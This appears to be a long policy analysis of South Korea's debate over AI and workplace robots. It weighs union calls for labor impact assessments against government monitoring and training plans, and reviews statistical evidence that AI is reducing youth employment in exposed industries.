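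Retraining and restrictions can work together, although ITIF treats retraining as the alternative. An employer cannot plan useful training without knowing which tasks a system will take over and who does them now, and an assessment would record both. In the few Korean workplaces that consulted workers about AI, new training needs were among the most common topics. In a survey cited by the OECD, only 6.9 percent of Korean workers said their firm had discussed AI with a union or a labor-management council.

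The OECD also finds that workers whose employers consult them about new technology are more positive about AI's effect on their jobs. Its survey covered finance and manufacturing workers in seven countries, not including Korea. Companies that consult their staff may treat them better in other ways, so consultation may not be the cause.

### Whose jobs an assessment would protect

ITIF's most damaging criticism is about whom the unions represent. Nearly 72 percent of public-sector workers are union members, compared with 0.1 percent of workers in firms with fewer than 30 employees, according to labor ministry data that ITIF quotes. Union members therefore tend to have stable, well-paid jobs, while younger and non-regular workers are more likely to work through platforms or as freelancers. ITIF concludes that policies designed to protect existing jobs may do little for the growing groups of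 workers.

ITIF's *Korea's Real Jobs Problem Isn't AI* (2026) reports that large firms account for 13.9 percent of Korean employment, against an OECD average of 32.2 percent. It also reports that workers in firms with five to nine employees earn about 54 percent of what workers earn in firms with 300 or more. If assessments made it harder for large firms to reorganize, they could protect the people who already hold these better-paid jobs but leave fewer of them for everyone else.

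Whether this objection holds depends mainly on whom the assessments cover. A study limited to Hyundai's own payroll would miss the subcontracted workers whose jobs Park thinks Atlas targets. If the study covered everyone whose work the robot changes, it would start with those workers, and they would be better off than under arrangements like Hyundai's August deal, in which a powerful union negotiates for its own members.

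Subcontracted workers would also need a role in the study, because a union at the lead company has little reason to argue for their interests. The Yellow Envelope Act may help here. Kim, the lawyer who wrote about the September guidance, advises lead companies to check whether they count as the employer of a subcontractor's workers if their AI system directly determines those workers' tasks, hours or evaluations.

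It is harder to decide how assessments should apply to small firms. The OECD notes that governments can adjust the burden of AI rules to the size of the firm, but exempting small employers would leave out the least protected workers. ITIF argues that Korean firms already hesitate to grow because they would lose subsidies and face heavier obligations. An exemption from assessments would give them another reason to stay small.

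An assessment also cannot easily protect people a company has not yet hired. In OECD case studies in eight countries, most firms that reduced jobs because of AI did so by moving staff or not replacing those who left, and many slowed their hiring. An assessment could estimate how many posts a company would leave unfilled, but nobody on a joint committee would represent the applicants. Union officials answer to their members and would be tempted to use the assessment to bargain for members' job security at the applicants' expense.

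The insider objection therefore still partly applies even to a broad assessment if the study is used mainly to bargain for the existing workforce. It is much weaker against a public assessment that includes subcontracted workers and unfilled posts.

### Ageing, productivity and robots

Korea's working-age population will shrink sharply in the coming decades, so growth will depend more on what each worker produces. ITIF puts Korea's output per hour at 70 to 75 percent of the American level, citing OECD data without giving the year. It says productivity growth has fallen from more than 3 percent a year in the early 2000s to about 1 percent. China installed 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, more than half of the world total. ITIF argues that slower adoption would not save Korean jobs in the long run, because companies would invest in countries where they could raise productivity faster.

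ITIF does not estimate how much investment would leave Korea. Hyundai chose Georgia for its first Atlas robots when Korea had no assessment rule, so the choice is not evidence that such a rule would lead companies to deploy robots abroad.

Both sides cite Korea's robot density, the highest in the world. ITIF puts it at 1,012 robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers in 2023 and calls it a competitive strength. Park mentioned a similar figure to The Korea Times when he rejected President Lee's comparison of union resistance with the Luddites. The figure suggests that collective bargaining has not kept robots out of Korean factories, and it seems to conflict with ITIF's complaint about slow adoption, at least in manufacturing.

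Korea's productivity problem lies largely outside its factories. ITIF itself notes that services employ about two-thirds of workers and are much less productive than manufacturing, and blames public policy for keeping firms small. Chang (2026), in *Korea betting on AI to fix productivity will make problem worse*, goes further, calling the problem structural rather than technological. If they are right, approving robots in car plants faster would do little to close the gap with the United States, although it might still matter a lot to a carmaker with Chinese competitors.

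AI may also help less with an aging workforce than ITIF implies. The OECD concludes that AI will not solve Korea's labor shortages by itself. In its survey, 37 percent of small and medium-sized firms had been short of workers in the previous two years, and 27 percent of those, or about one in ten of all the firms, said generative AI helped to make up for it. Kim Gi-min found that in 2023, just after adoption, sales per worker grew more slowly at workplaces that had adopted AI than at those that had not. One year is too short to judge the technology, since companies pay for new systems and reorganize their work before they see the gains.

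### What employers want instead

KEF chairman Sohn Kyung-shik set out the employers' approach at the International Labour Conference in Geneva on June 10, 2026. He called for more flexible labor rules and named "strong protections for regular workers and a standardized working-hour system" as two that needed changing (Nam, 2026, *KEF chairman urges cooperative labor relations in AI transformation at ILO*). He also asked for investment in infrastructure and more vocational training. He said companies should make every effort to keep jobs secure and unions should stop making excessive demands, such as those for large bonuses at Samsung Electronics. Nam's report does not mention impact assessments.

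The KEF's position predates the dispute over Atlas. Asia Business Daily's *KCCI "In the AI Era, Labor Market Flexibility Must Be Increased* reported a similar call in October 2024. The headline credits the Korea Chamber of Commerce and Industry, but the call seems to have been the KEF's, because the text names the employers' federation and its vice chairman, Lee Dong-geun. Lee complained that the National Assembly had not begun to discuss labor reform even though AI and robots were replacing jobs, which is a stronger claim about job losses than ITIF accepts. He also wanted employers to be able to bring in substitute workers, who, like robots, would weaken the effect of a strike.

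Other business groups also want a more flexible labor market. At a July 2026 seminar, Kim Chang-beom, vice chairman of the Federation of Korean Industries, said Korean companies could hardly lead in the AI era while tied to a rigid labor market from the industrial age (이호길, 2026, *한경협 “AI 시대에 맞는 새로운 고용 패러다임 모색해야”*). In August the KEF asked for looser labor rules in the law on mega special zones. *Labor deregulation push for megaproject zones sparks backlash* (Yi, 2026) reported that the government was already considering exceptions for its chip and AI projects, and that unions feared these would become the norm.

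The best argument for flexibility is also about outsiders. If companies could more easily move or dismiss regular employees, they might hire more of them and rely less on subcontractors and short contracts. ITIF makes a similar case and would combine easier dismissal with retraining and temporary income support. But the 13 percent figure is a problem for this plan, because where so few adults retrain, workers who lose a secure job to a machine have a poor chance of retraining for another. Easier dismissal would first require the training system that ITIF says Korea lacks.

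## The government's position: adapt, monitor and negotiate

President Lee set out his view of workplace robots ten weeks before he met the KCTU. On January 29, 2026, the day the Hyundai union complained about the unmanned factory, he told aides that "once the massive wagon starts rolling, we cannot stop it". He recalled the workers who broke machines when steam engines arrived, and said people needed to learn new skills and adjust quickly, according to The Korea Times. He also suggested that the union's vow to keep robots out might be part of its protest strategy.

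On this view, a study that might delay the machines has little point, and the state's job is to help people cope with them. Lee accepted that responsibility, calling in the same remarks for fundamental policies to prepare for extreme polarization in an AI-driven economy.

His government also wants companies to adopt AI quickly. It pledged to invest 100 trillion won in AI, and its 2026 budget proposal set aside 10.1 trillion won for this, according to Jang. Lee chose the head of LG's AI research institute as science minister and an executive from Naver's cloud business as the senior presidential secretary for AI. Given these commitments, the government has reason to be wary of a rule that might slow companies down.

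Lee's tone softened in the spring. In March he told the Economic, Social and Labor Council that he hoped it would not rush but would "open a new path through dialogue". On May 22 he met Gilbert Houngbo, the director-general of the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN labor agency. According to Asia Business Daily's *President Lee Tells ILO Director-General*, Lee told him that AI replacing jobs would become a major issue worldwide and asked what Korea should do, especially in labor policy. He added that the government was working to make AI's effect on labor positive and to protect the rights of all working people.

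The difference in audience may explain part of the change. In January Lee was responding to a union that had threatened to bar robots from its factories. In May he was hosting a UN official, and the public account comes from his spokesperson. Still, in January he had presented job loss mainly as something workers must adapt to, and by May he was describing it as a problem the government itself needed help with. He does not suggest in either account that employers should do anything before they install a system.

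### The Council's AI committee

On March 19, the Council held its first plenary session under Lee and set up seven committees. The committee on "labor-management coexistence in the AI transition" is the government's main forum for negotiating over AI. It is supposed to map how AI spreads through workplaces and changes jobs and skills, and to work out how labor and management could cooperate.

The Council's chairman, Kim Jihyung, said the committee would focus on practical effects in the workplace, not on the technology in the abstract. The issues he named included job insecurity, retraining, safety nets, responsibility for accidents caused by AI systems, and the sharing of productivity gains, according to The Korea Times. A research group at the Council had drawn up 12 questions in 2025 as a starting agenda.

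The committee could discuss labor impact assessments as part of this task, since mapping AI's effects requires information from each workplace. But Kim's reported list does not include a study before adoption, and the KCTU, which wants one, does not take part. The FKTU could raise the idea instead. Even then, an agreement among the three sides would not by itself bind individual employers, and the National Assembly would probably have to legislate.

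Progress has been slow. On August 12, Labor Minister Kim Young-hoon told a National Assembly committee that labor, management and the government had begun to discuss the AI transition, along with youth jobs and industrial safety, according to 뉴스토마토's *김영훈 "AI 대전환 대도약 기회"* (2026). That was nearly five months after the plenary session. No agreement on AI from the committee is publicly known.

### The industrial transformation act

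The government's monitoring and support measures are based on the Act on Employment Security Support Following Industrial Transformation. The Act is meant for workers whose jobs are at risk from AI and other digital technology, or from the move away from carbon-heavy industries.

The Act grew out of a bill that Lee Sujin, a Democratic Party lawmaker, proposed in September 2021. The labor ministry said then that it would publish a five-year plan in the second half of 2022 if the bill became law, according to The Asia Business Daily. The first plan under the Act appeared in July 2026, about four years later than the ministry had said.

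MLex's *South Korea adopts job security support plan amid AI, green transition* (2026) gives early June 2026 as the date the Act took effect. This is probably the date of an amendment, because the National Assembly passed the Act in October 2023 and it first took effect in April 2024.

The known duties fall on the state. The government must draw up a basic plan, and the labor ministry consults an expert committee on employment stability. 신 (2026) reported in *"산업전환 충격 최소화"…노동부, 고용안정 위원회 개최* that the committee met on June 19 to give its views before the ministry finished the plan. Accounts of the Act and the plan describe companies mainly as recipients of support, and none mentions a duty on employers to study a system's effects, tell workers about it in advance or postpone a purchase.

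The government's one other way to influence individual companies is to attach conditions to its money. In June several ministries announced a scheme linking financial support for companies to jobs. They said they feared that AI and industrial change would strengthen the trend towards growth without employment, according to a weekly policy digest by the law firm 법무법인 세종 (2026). A ministry could in principle refuse a subsidy to a company that had not assessed how its robots would affect its staff. But that would not affect a company that paid for the robots itself, as a large carmaker could.

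### The July plan

The government adopted the Basic Plan for Employment Stability in Industrial Transformation on July 9, 2026. It follows seven principles that labor, management and the government drew up, according to 뉴스토마토's *AI발 일자리 충격에…성과공유형 성장펀드 '6000억 추가' 조성* (2026). The first principle is constant monitoring of the labor market, and the last is more social dialogue. The article does not name the unions that took part.

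The Prime Minister's Office presented AI as a partner for human workers, not a replacement. However, *5년안 100만명 AI 직업훈련…정부, 일자리 충격 선제 대응* (박, 2026) reports that the plan was based on a gloomier analysis, in which the government believes AI has begun to threaten jobs and is already replacing people in simple, repetitive work. This is somewhat at odds with what Lee told the KCTU three months earlier, although a person can believe that job losses have started and still think that fear of them is excessive.

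The plan's most concrete promise is to provide AI training to more than one million people between 2026 and 2030. The labor minister said in August that 196,000 people had taken such training in the first half of 2026, three times as many as a year earlier. If both figures count the same courses, the government reached nearly a fifth of its five-year target in six months. These figures do not measure how many participants kept a job or found a new one because of the training.

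### What the dashboard would measure

The plan's best-known instrument is the Korean-style Canary Dashboard, named after the canaries coal miners used to detect poisonous gas. It is modeled on a tool from Stanford University's Digital Economy Lab that tracks AI's effects on jobs. The labor ministry hopes to launch the dashboard in the second half of 2027 and says it will do so by 2028 at the latest, according to Financial News' *'AI Shock' Job Dashboard to Be Launched* (2026).

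The ministry first has to develop a Korean index of AI exposure, which measures how much an occupation's tasks overlap with what AI can do. It wants its own index so that the scores reflect what people in Korean occupations do. The dashboard would then monitor the exposed occupations in real time for unusual changes, according to 서울신문's *AI발 실업 쓰나미, '임금보험'으로 대응한다* (2026).

An exposure score alone does not show whether jobs are being lost. Translators, for example, may have a high score in a year when translation agencies are hiring. To warn of job losses, the dashboard must combine the scores with frequently updated figures on employment or hiring in each occupation, and separate the effects of AI from those of a recession or a fall in exports. Reports of the plan do not specify which employment records the ministry will use, how detailed they will be or how it will separate these causes.

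If the ministry uses existing records, the dashboard could show how employment changed from 2023 or 2024 onwards, which would make its late start less of a problem. But workers who lose their jobs before the dashboard is ready will get no warning from it.

The government will also publish an Industrial Transition Job Map. The July reports don't give a publication date or identify the underlying data. Judging by its name, the map will show which jobs are growing or shrinking as industries change. That would help someone choosing a training course more than a worker who wants to know what technology their employer is about to buy.

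The ministry also plans to use the existing employment impact assessment to assess industries at risk over the next year and the next five years. This assessment is usually done late, and critics said that this weakened the government's ability to predict how many workers its large chip and AI projects would need, according to 이 (2026), in *[단독] 고용영향평가 사전평가 10% 그쳐…메가프로젝트 인력예측 놓친다*. If ministries often start their own projects without an assessment, the promise to foresee what private companies will do deserves some skepticism.

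### What happens after a warning

The labor ministry's plan says much less about how officials would respond to warning signs than about how they would detect them. A ministry official told Financial News that experts and people on the ground had stressed "watching" while the plan was being drafted. The official said the ministry would identify real changes quickly, share them with society and "respond flexibly to weak points in policy and institutions". A committee on employment stability is to adapt the response to each sector.

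No report mentions a threshold, such as a certain fall in an occupation's employment, that would require the government to act, or a payment or training place that workers would be entitled to after a warning. The new plan seems vaguer in this respect than its predecessor. In 2021 the government proposed an analysis center at the Korea Employment Information Service to monitor industries such as steel, refining and cement. Support was to start when the center found signs of job losses, according to The Asia Business Daily.

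The plan does include a detailed measure for regions at risk, the Just Transition Special Zone. The government would designate regions where the end of high-carbon industries seriously threatens the economy and jobs, ideally before the damage occurs. Each zone would receive money and administrative help to keep people in work and attract new industries. Likely candidates include South Chungcheong province, Ulsan, Yeosu and Pohang, where coal power, cars, petrochemicals, steel and cement are concentrated. The government also planned to pass a special law in the second half of 2026 for workers at coal-fired power plants and the areas around the plants.

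As reported, these zones are a response to carbon policy, not AI. A sudden fall in call center jobs would not qualify a district for one, partly because the losses would probably be scattered over many cities. Ulsan is an exception. It is home to Hyundai's main car plant, so a zone created there for environmental reasons could also help people who had lost work to robots, though only after the company had decided to automate.

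### National monitoring and a study at one workplace

The dashboard would show whether employment in an occupation is falling nationwide, but not how an employer's next AI system will affect its staff.

Suppose a bank wants a chatbot to replace 60 of the 100 agents at a call center, and Korea has 300,000 such agents. A competent labor impact assessment would identify the 60 posts before the bank installed the system, so the agents could ask for transfers, training or a slower schedule while the bank could still change its plan. On a national dashboard, the loss would appear months later as a 0.02 percent fall in the number of agents, too small to distinguish from ordinary variation. The trend would become clear only after many employers had done the same, and by then the first agents might have been looking for work for a year.

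Employment figures also omit much of what the unions complain about. When the railway cut its track crews from eight people to seven, they could have shown the lost post but not the extra work for the remaining seven. A camera in a train cab or an app that tracks a parcel driver's heart rate may not change the number of jobs. A national survey of workers could detect some of these harms, but the government's AI survey this autumn did not include workers.

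The government can fairly answer that monitoring would catch effects that workplace studies miss. About half of Korean workers have used generative AI for work, many of them probably without a formal employer decision that could trigger an assessment. If their companies gradually hire fewer graduates as a result, people at any one workplace may not notice, but national figures broken down by age and occupation could show the decline. Monitoring also covers small firms without making them write a report. And it has no threshold of the kind Lee complained about on April 10, so employers cannot avoid it by calling an AI system ordinary software.

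This argument supports building the dashboard more strongly than it supports relying on the dashboard alone. It is also a reconstruction, because the government has not published reasons for preferring national monitoring to the KCTU's proposal. The two could support each other. If employers had to file their assessments, the labor ministry could add up the planned reductions in an occupation and give a warning before people lost their jobs. Without those filings, it has to infer employers' plans from later changes in employment.

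### A new social contract

The government leaves the hardest questions about money to negotiation. At the ILO's annual conference in Geneva on June 10, Labor Minister Kim, a former head of the KCTU, said that AI's benefits must reach subcontractors and local communities as well as lead companies. He called for a "new social contract" in which fair distribution pays for reinvestment and growth, but conceded that nobody could yet say precisely what it should contain (Kim, 2026, *Kim Young-hoon calls for new social contract*). In Seoul on July 14, he argued that society as a whole had produced the enormous profits from AI, and announced a public debate involving labor, management and academics (권, 2026, *김영훈 노동부 장관 "AI 성과, 기업만의 몫 아냐*).

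This language is much closer to the KCTU's than Lee's wagon metaphor was. The minister said that innovation could not continue at the expense of any one party, and he wanted to extend democracy from the public square to the workplace. A union official could reasonably ask how workers can take part in workplace democracy if they do not know what their employer is about to install. In his reported remarks, the minister did not address that question and spoke mostly about how to divide the gains from AI once companies have made them.

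The July plan takes some steps in this direction. The government will add 600 billion won to a fund through which the public can invest in AI, chips and other strategic industries. However, people need savings to invest in it, and someone who has just lost a job may have none. The plan would also change a fund for cooperation between large companies and their suppliers, so that suppliers could use the money to retrain staff for different tasks or keep them employed. This may do more for the subcontracted workers whom Park Sang-man described.

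For workers who have to take a worse-paid job, the government promised only to start a discussion. Financial News' *Discussion on Ways to Offset Wages Cut by AI* (2026) reports that the ministry found it hard to offer a short-term solution. It pointed to a Danish proposal for insurance that would cover 30 to 50 percent of the wages a worker loses after changing jobs, and to Germany's compensation for coal mining and power workers who lose their jobs or retire early because of the coal phaseout. The ministry wants unions and employers to discuss everything, including whether compensation is needed. It also put a basic income for an age of automation on the agenda.

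Funding is the plan's weak point. Jeong Heung-jun, a professor of management at Seoul National University of Science and Technology, said the plan was significant because it covered the safety net as well as training. But he said the government should consider new sources of revenue, such as a robot tax or a digital tax. A labor ministry official said the overall budget was not yet settled.

The lack of a budget matters for the choice between the government's approach and the KCTU's. Advance warning matters less if workers who lose their jobs to AI can count on most of their old wage and a useful training course. Until the government pays for that support, workers bear most of the cost of adapting.

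### September 3 and the missing reply

Lee had another chance to discuss the KCTU's request when he met the two federations' leaders for tea on September 3. They agreed on a timetable for the retirement age. Lee also welcomed the KCTU's internal debate about returning to social dialogue and asked both federations to look for solutions through that dialogue. According to Financial News, he asked them to address how AI is changing work and the growing gap between winners and losers in the economy.

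At the meeting, the federations' leaders discussed the Mega Project, the government's program of large investments in chips and AI. Lee called it essential for future generations. The leaders replied that it would succeed only if labor took an active part, and that unions and employers should settle disputed points in the special zones bill through dialogue. One disputed point was whether companies in the zones could exceed the 52-hour limit on the working week. The published summary, from the president's spokesperson, does not mention labor impact assessments. Yang may have raised them without the spokesperson recording it, but by September the federations had a more urgent dispute with the government.

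The government does not present either the July plan or the labor ministry's bargaining guidance, issued on the day of the tea, as an answer to the KCTU, and no official reply to the April proposal had come to light by early December 2026. The lack of a reply is not quite a refusal, but the measures announced since April require the state to monitor, train and subsidize, and leave employers free to introduce AI without first studying its effects.

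Lee's invitation to social dialogue is probably the closest thing to an answer the KCTU has received. Accepting it would mean negotiating the proposal with the employers who would have to carry out the assessments, and they could block any agreement. That gives the KCTU a practical reason to hesitate, besides its memories of 1998. The KCTU could also press its case outside the Council, because the labor minister has promised to review the July plan every year and develop it together with labor and management.

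## Is AI already costing jobs in Korea?

Researchers have not found that AI has reduced total employment in Korea, but the number of people in their twenties working in industries such as computer programming, where AI can now do much of a beginner's work, has fallen steeply. AI is probably one cause. Youth employment was already falling when ChatGPT came out, though, the young population is shrinking, and employers increasingly prefer experienced recruits. Lee's remark that fear of job losses should not be excessive therefore fits total employment better than the prospects of new graduates.

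### Exposure, replaced tasks and lost jobs

AI exposure, replaced tasks and lost jobs are different things, though news reports often treat one as proof of another. Suppose software could do 60 percent of a bookkeeper's work. Bookkeeping then has high exposure, even if no company has bought the software. If a company buys it and uses it for a tenth of the bookkeeping, AI has replaced some tasks. A job is lost only if the company dismisses a bookkeeper, leaves a post empty or hires fewer people than it would have without the software. The company may instead give the bookkeeper other work.

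An occupation's AI exposure score depends heavily on the method used. In a Korea Labor Institute report on AI and inequality, 노, 이 and 권 use two well-known indexes. One, by the economist Michael Webb, compares the text of AI patents with descriptions of occupations. The other, by Edward Felten and colleagues, estimates how much the capabilities of language models such as ChatGPT overlap with the abilities an occupation needs. Telemarketers and university professors are among the most exposed 5 percent of occupations on Felten's index but among the least exposed 5 percent on Webb's.

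Estimates of how many jobs AI could automate also vary. Jang's *The Lee Jae-myung Administration's Artificial Intelligence Promotion Policy* gives two estimates of the share of employed Koreans in jobs that generative AI might automate, 9.8 percent by one method and about 25 percent by another. Neither figure is a forecast of job losses.

The best-known figure on replaced tasks comes from a survey that Cho (2026) reported for the news outlet E-daily on April 6 in *S. Korea: Experts call for targeted support for vulnerable workers*. About 71 percent of firms said AI had replaced some of their work, around a tenth of tasks on average. Experts said jobs had not yet fallen sharply. A firm with 100 employees that automated a tenth of its tasks could cut up to ten jobs, or it could keep its staff and produce more.

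The English extract of Cho's article does not name the organization that ran the survey or give the number of firms, and the original has not been found. The 71 percent figure is unlikely to describe Korean firms in general, since only 31 percent of small and medium-sized firms told the OECD that they used AI. The sample probably overrepresented large companies or companies already using AI.

In August 2025 the broadcaster KBS, the Korea Labor Institute and the KEF surveyed 110 companies, and 71 percent of them used AI, AI-equipped robots or both, according to 노 and colleagues. Nearly half of these companies had at least 1,000 employees. The 71 percent is close to the previous survey's figure, which may be a coincidence. The two are easy to confuse, but this one measures the use of AI, not the replacement of work.

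### Older AI and permanent jobs

The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and the Labour Market in Korea* (2025) finds little evidence so far that AI has reduced total employment across OECD member countries. In Korea, however, it links some older kinds of AI to slower growth in full-time, permanent jobs for young people, for workers with low or medium education, and in manufacturing. These older systems mostly classify things or make predictions, while generative AI produces text, images and code.

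According to *AIと韓国労働市場の変化* (Bang, 2026), a presentation by a Korea Labor Institute researcher, the analysis used employment insurance records, which cover Korea's regular workers, and grouped the workers by both occupation and industry. Accountants in shipbuilding, for example, would be in a different group from accountants in retail, so a slump in the shipyards is less likely to look like an effect of AI on accountants.

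For each of 4,633 groups, the researchers compared the change in employment between 2018 and 2023 with the occupation's exposure to AI. They controlled for the occupation's exposure to robots and ordinary software, how routine its work was, and the group's employment trend before 2018. Without these controls, they might have blamed AI for job losses caused by industrial robots or older office software.

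An occupation's employment grew about 5.5 percent less over the five years for every ten places higher it ranked on a 100-place scale of exposure to older AI. Pay hardly changed. The employment result meets only the loosest usual standard of statistical significance, and it depends on adjusting for software and robots. Without that adjustment, more exposed occupations had slightly faster employment growth, although that difference could easily have been chance.

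The evidence for differences between groups of workers is weaker still. The estimated effect on young workers was nearly twice that on middle-aged workers, but the margin of error was large enough that the true effects could be the same. The estimates for manufacturing and services were close. The study is some evidence that older AI held back permanent jobs for young people and in manufacturing, but it does not establish that either group was affected more than others.

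Occupations with more exposure to generative AI had no clear change in employment, and their wages rose faster. But these occupations were already growing faster than others between 2015 and 2018, before ChatGPT existed. If that trend would otherwise have continued, it could hide job losses. Bang warns that the analysis might show no effect, or even a gain, when generative AI was reducing employment. The data also end about a year after ChatGPT's release.

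Highly exposed occupations also fared very differently. Between 2018 and 2023, IT systems and web specialists grew from 1.27 to 2.06 percent of the workers in the records, while writers, translators and publishing professionals fell from 1.04 to 0.27 percent. Revisions to Korea's occupational codes may explain part of that fall, and most of the period came before ChatGPT, but exposure scores did not predict which occupation would grow.

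### Insurance records to 2024

노 and colleagues extend the analysis by a year, to the end of 2024, and find that employment did not fall in occupations more exposed to generative AI. Wages in those occupations rose slightly faster, by about 0.9 percentage points for every ten places on the exposure scale. This agrees with the OECD study but does not independently confirm it, because both studies use the same insurance records and a similar method, and Bang's earlier work with a co-author influenced both.

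The researchers also followed about 8.2 million people who had jobs in 2019. Those in more exposed occupations were no more likely than the rest to be out of work in 2024. They worked about a tenth of a day less a month and earned about 0.6 percent less, or roughly 175,000 won a year. The researchers consider these losses economically negligible. Final pay data for 2024 were not yet available, so they estimated that year's wages from earlier patterns and monthly reports.

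The paper also found no widening gaps attributable to AI between high-paid and low-paid workers, older and younger workers, or employees of large and small firms.

This study has a serious limitation as evidence in the dispute over young workers. The 8.2 million do not include people who were still at university in 2019 and later failed to find work. The analysis of whole occupations does include newcomers, but it counts everyone aged 39 or under as young, so the number of young workers would stay the same if a company hired a 35-year-old programmer instead of a 25-year-old.

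The records also leave out day laborers, many platform workers and people who work fewer than 60 hours a month. At the end of 2023, the records covered about 18 million of Korea's 20.8 million employees. Freelance translators and illustrators could lose much of their income without affecting the results. The paper cautions that generative AI was still at an early stage in 2024, and AI systems have become much more capable since.

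### Young people in exposed industries

The Bank of Korea found a clearer change among people aged 15 to 29. In *AI Diffusion and Youth Employment*, Oh and Han (2025) found from National Pension Service records that young people held 211,000 fewer jobs than three years earlier. Industries with high AI exposure accounted for 208,000 of the lost jobs. In August 2026 the Bank extended the period to four years, from June 2022 to June 2026. The loss had grown to 285,000 jobs, 268,000 of them (94 percent) in exposed industries, according to IANS's *AI-exposed sectors see sharp drop in youth employment* (2026).

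*AI 시대, 먼저 사라진 청년 일자리…4년간 26만개 감소* (홍, 2026) reports that over four years, youth employment fell by 31.4 percent in information services, 27.4 percent in publishing, 16.6 percent in computer programming and related services, and 11.6 percent in professional services. But people in their fifties gained 230,000 jobs over the same period, including 173,000 in industries exposed to AI.

The 94 percent is the share of the fall in youth employment that occurred in AI-exposed industries, not the share that AI caused. An industry's exposure does not show whether a particular company used AI. To judge how unusual the figure is, readers would need to know what share of young workers these industries employed in 2022. Workers also leave the youth figures when they turn 30, even if they keep their jobs, so the total falls whenever fewer young people start work than turn 30.

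Asia Business Daily's *AI Accelerates Youth Unemployment* (2026) reports more direct evidence from the Bank's hiring figures. People aged 15 to 29 made up 36.9 percent of new hires between 2014 and 2019 but 29.3 percent between 2024 and 2026. Young people also became more likely to leave work. In exposed industries, the number losing their jobs was about a third higher than in 2016 to 2019.

Two of the Bank's findings point more specifically to AI. Before generative AI, graduates of four-year universities had about the same unemployment rate as young people with less education. Since its arrival, the graduates' rate has averaged 7.0 percent, compared with 5.4 percent for the less educated group. AI that writes reports and organizes data might hurt graduates more, whereas a general shortage of jobs would not obviously do so. Youth employment also fell more in industries that used AI mainly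 to automate work than in those that used it mainly to assist people.

Even so, Oh Sam-il, who leads the Bank's employment research team, said it was hard to call AI the main cause. He thinks it has sped up changes in hiring and work that were already under way. The Bank's researchers also think the decline may not continue, since young people use AI the most and companies will eventually need experienced staff.

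This is consistent with the Korea Labor Institute's results. If companies keep their current employees and hire fewer beginners, people who already had jobs in 2019 will notice little change, while new graduates will have trouble finding work. Jang found no evidence from Korea of job cuts attributable to AI, but reports that companies expecting better AI are already hiring less.

### The figures for 2026

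In mid-2026, much of the alarm was about stable jobs. Herald Business analyzed data from the Ministry of Data and Statistics and found that Korea had 16.74 million regular wage workers in May, 7,000 fewer than a year earlier. Regular workers are employees who can expect to keep their jobs for at least a year. Their number had not fallen year on year since December 1999, after the Asian financial crisis.

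The fall was much larger among younger people than overall, with 164,000 fewer regular workers in their twenties and 33,000 fewer in their thirties. Manufacturing accounted for 92,000 of these 197,000 losses, which suggests the industrial slump mattered at least as much as office AI. In information and communications, however, the number of regular workers in their twenties fell by 57,000, while the number in their thirties rose by 26,000. People in the industry said software companies were choosing experienced developers over beginners.

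The government said it was too early to blame AI for the fall in employment, and pointed to weak manufacturing, slower growth and cautious hiring. Total employment also fell by 40,000 in May, which *Employment Slips on War Fallout as Number of Employed Falls* (Financial News, 2026) attributes to manufacturing and the long war in the Middle East. By July total employment was growing again, but youth employment was not. *Young Korean workers hit hardest as AI automation slashes jobs* (Park Han-sol, 2026) reports that more than half of July's youth job losses were in industries with high AI exposure. In earlier years, youth job losses had come mainly from manufacturing and in-person services.

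Later figures show the same split by age. 이 (2026) reports in *AI 시대 반도체 고용 7% 뛰었는데…청년 일자리는 5.5만명 줄었다* that, according to labor ministry data for September, there were 55,000 fewer insured workers aged 29 or under than a year earlier, although semiconductor employment rose by 7 percent. In October, 이희경 (2026) reported in *산업 전망 좋아도 청년 일자리는 없어* that more than 180,000 fewer people aged 15 to 29 were in work than a year earlier. The information and communications sector had lost the most.

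The newest statistics, published on November 25, show that Korea had 406,000 more wage jobs in the second quarter than a year earlier, the biggest increase in 13 quarters (권, 2026, *2분기 임금일자리 40.6만개↑… 13분기來 최대 기록했지만 20대는 5.6만개 나홀로 감소*). Health and social welfare jobs held by people aged 60 or over drove the growth. People in their twenties or younger were the only age group to lose jobs, with 56,000 fewer.

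This increase is consistent with the fall in regular workers in May, because the November statistics count jobs of every kind, including temporary ones, and one person can hold two. Both sets of figures suggest that employment is moving towards older people.

Young people who do find work are also getting less secure jobs. *AI에 밀려… 청년층 정규직 진입 장벽 높아져* (송은아, 2026) reports on a Bank of Korea note of October 26, which found that job quality had worsened only for workers under 30, while temporary and daily work had become less common among older workers. The note cites semiconductor-led growth and AI's replacement of basic tasks as factors. It also finds that youth employment and unemployment rates look better than they did in the 2010s, so the recent decline started from a fairly strong position.

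### Other reasons for the fall in youth hiring

The timing makes it unlikely that AI started the decline in youth employment. By July 2026 the decline had lasted 45 consecutive months, according to Asia Business Daily's *July Employment Increases by 108,000... Youth Unemployment Hits Four-Year High*, so it began in November 2022. ChatGPT came out on the last day of that month, and even at the end of 2023 only 5 percent of Korean workplaces used AI. In the insurance records analyzed in 서울신문's *작가·경리·SW 개발자… AI 도입 뒤 청년 고용 급감* (2026), the decline starts slightly earlier, in the autumn of 2022, but employment fell particularly sharply among young writers, bookkeepers and software developers.

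Population decline explains part of the fall in the number of young workers. *A Tug-of-War?* (Mun, 2026) reports that Korea's youth population shrank from 12.88 million in 2000 to 10.40 million in 2024. A smaller population means fewer young workers even if everyone finds a job as easily as before. But it does not explain why the share of young people who are working has fallen every month since May 2024, a year and a half after the number of young workers began its continuous decline. Population therefore explains the early part of the fall better than it explains the past two years.

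Employers' preference for experienced recruits is harder to separate from AI. In February 2025 the Bank of Korea estimated that this preference accounted for 40 percent of the gap in regular employment between people in their twenties and those in their thirties, according to Asia Business Daily's *Narrowed Job Market for 20s*. The preference predates generative AI, but AI may strengthen it, because a company that automates beginners' tasks has less reason to hire and train beginners.

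Technology companies also hired heavily during the pandemic, so the Bank's starting point of June 2022 may have been unusually high. A return to normal could explain a large drop in the first year or two, but it is a less convincing reason for losses still being concentrated in information and communications in 2026. The Bank adds that remote work gives juniors fewer chances to learn from senior colleagues, which makes experienced staff relatively more valuable.

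The make-up of economic growth could also weaken hiring, even if nobody used AI. In August the Korea Labor Institute cut its forecast of job growth for 2026 to less than half the 210,000 it had predicted, 이 (2026) reports in *반도체 성장에도 '고용 한파'…올해 취업자 증가 전망 10만명대로 대폭 '하향'*. The institute said economic growth was concentrated in industries that create few jobs, such as semiconductors.

Some of those affected no longer appear in the unemployment rate. *More young Koreans opt out of labor market amid AI shift* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that the share of people aged 20 to 34 classed as "resting" rose by about half between 2019 and 2025. People in this group are not working, studying or looking for a job, and give no specific reason. The Bank of Korea linked the rise to both AI and weak growth.

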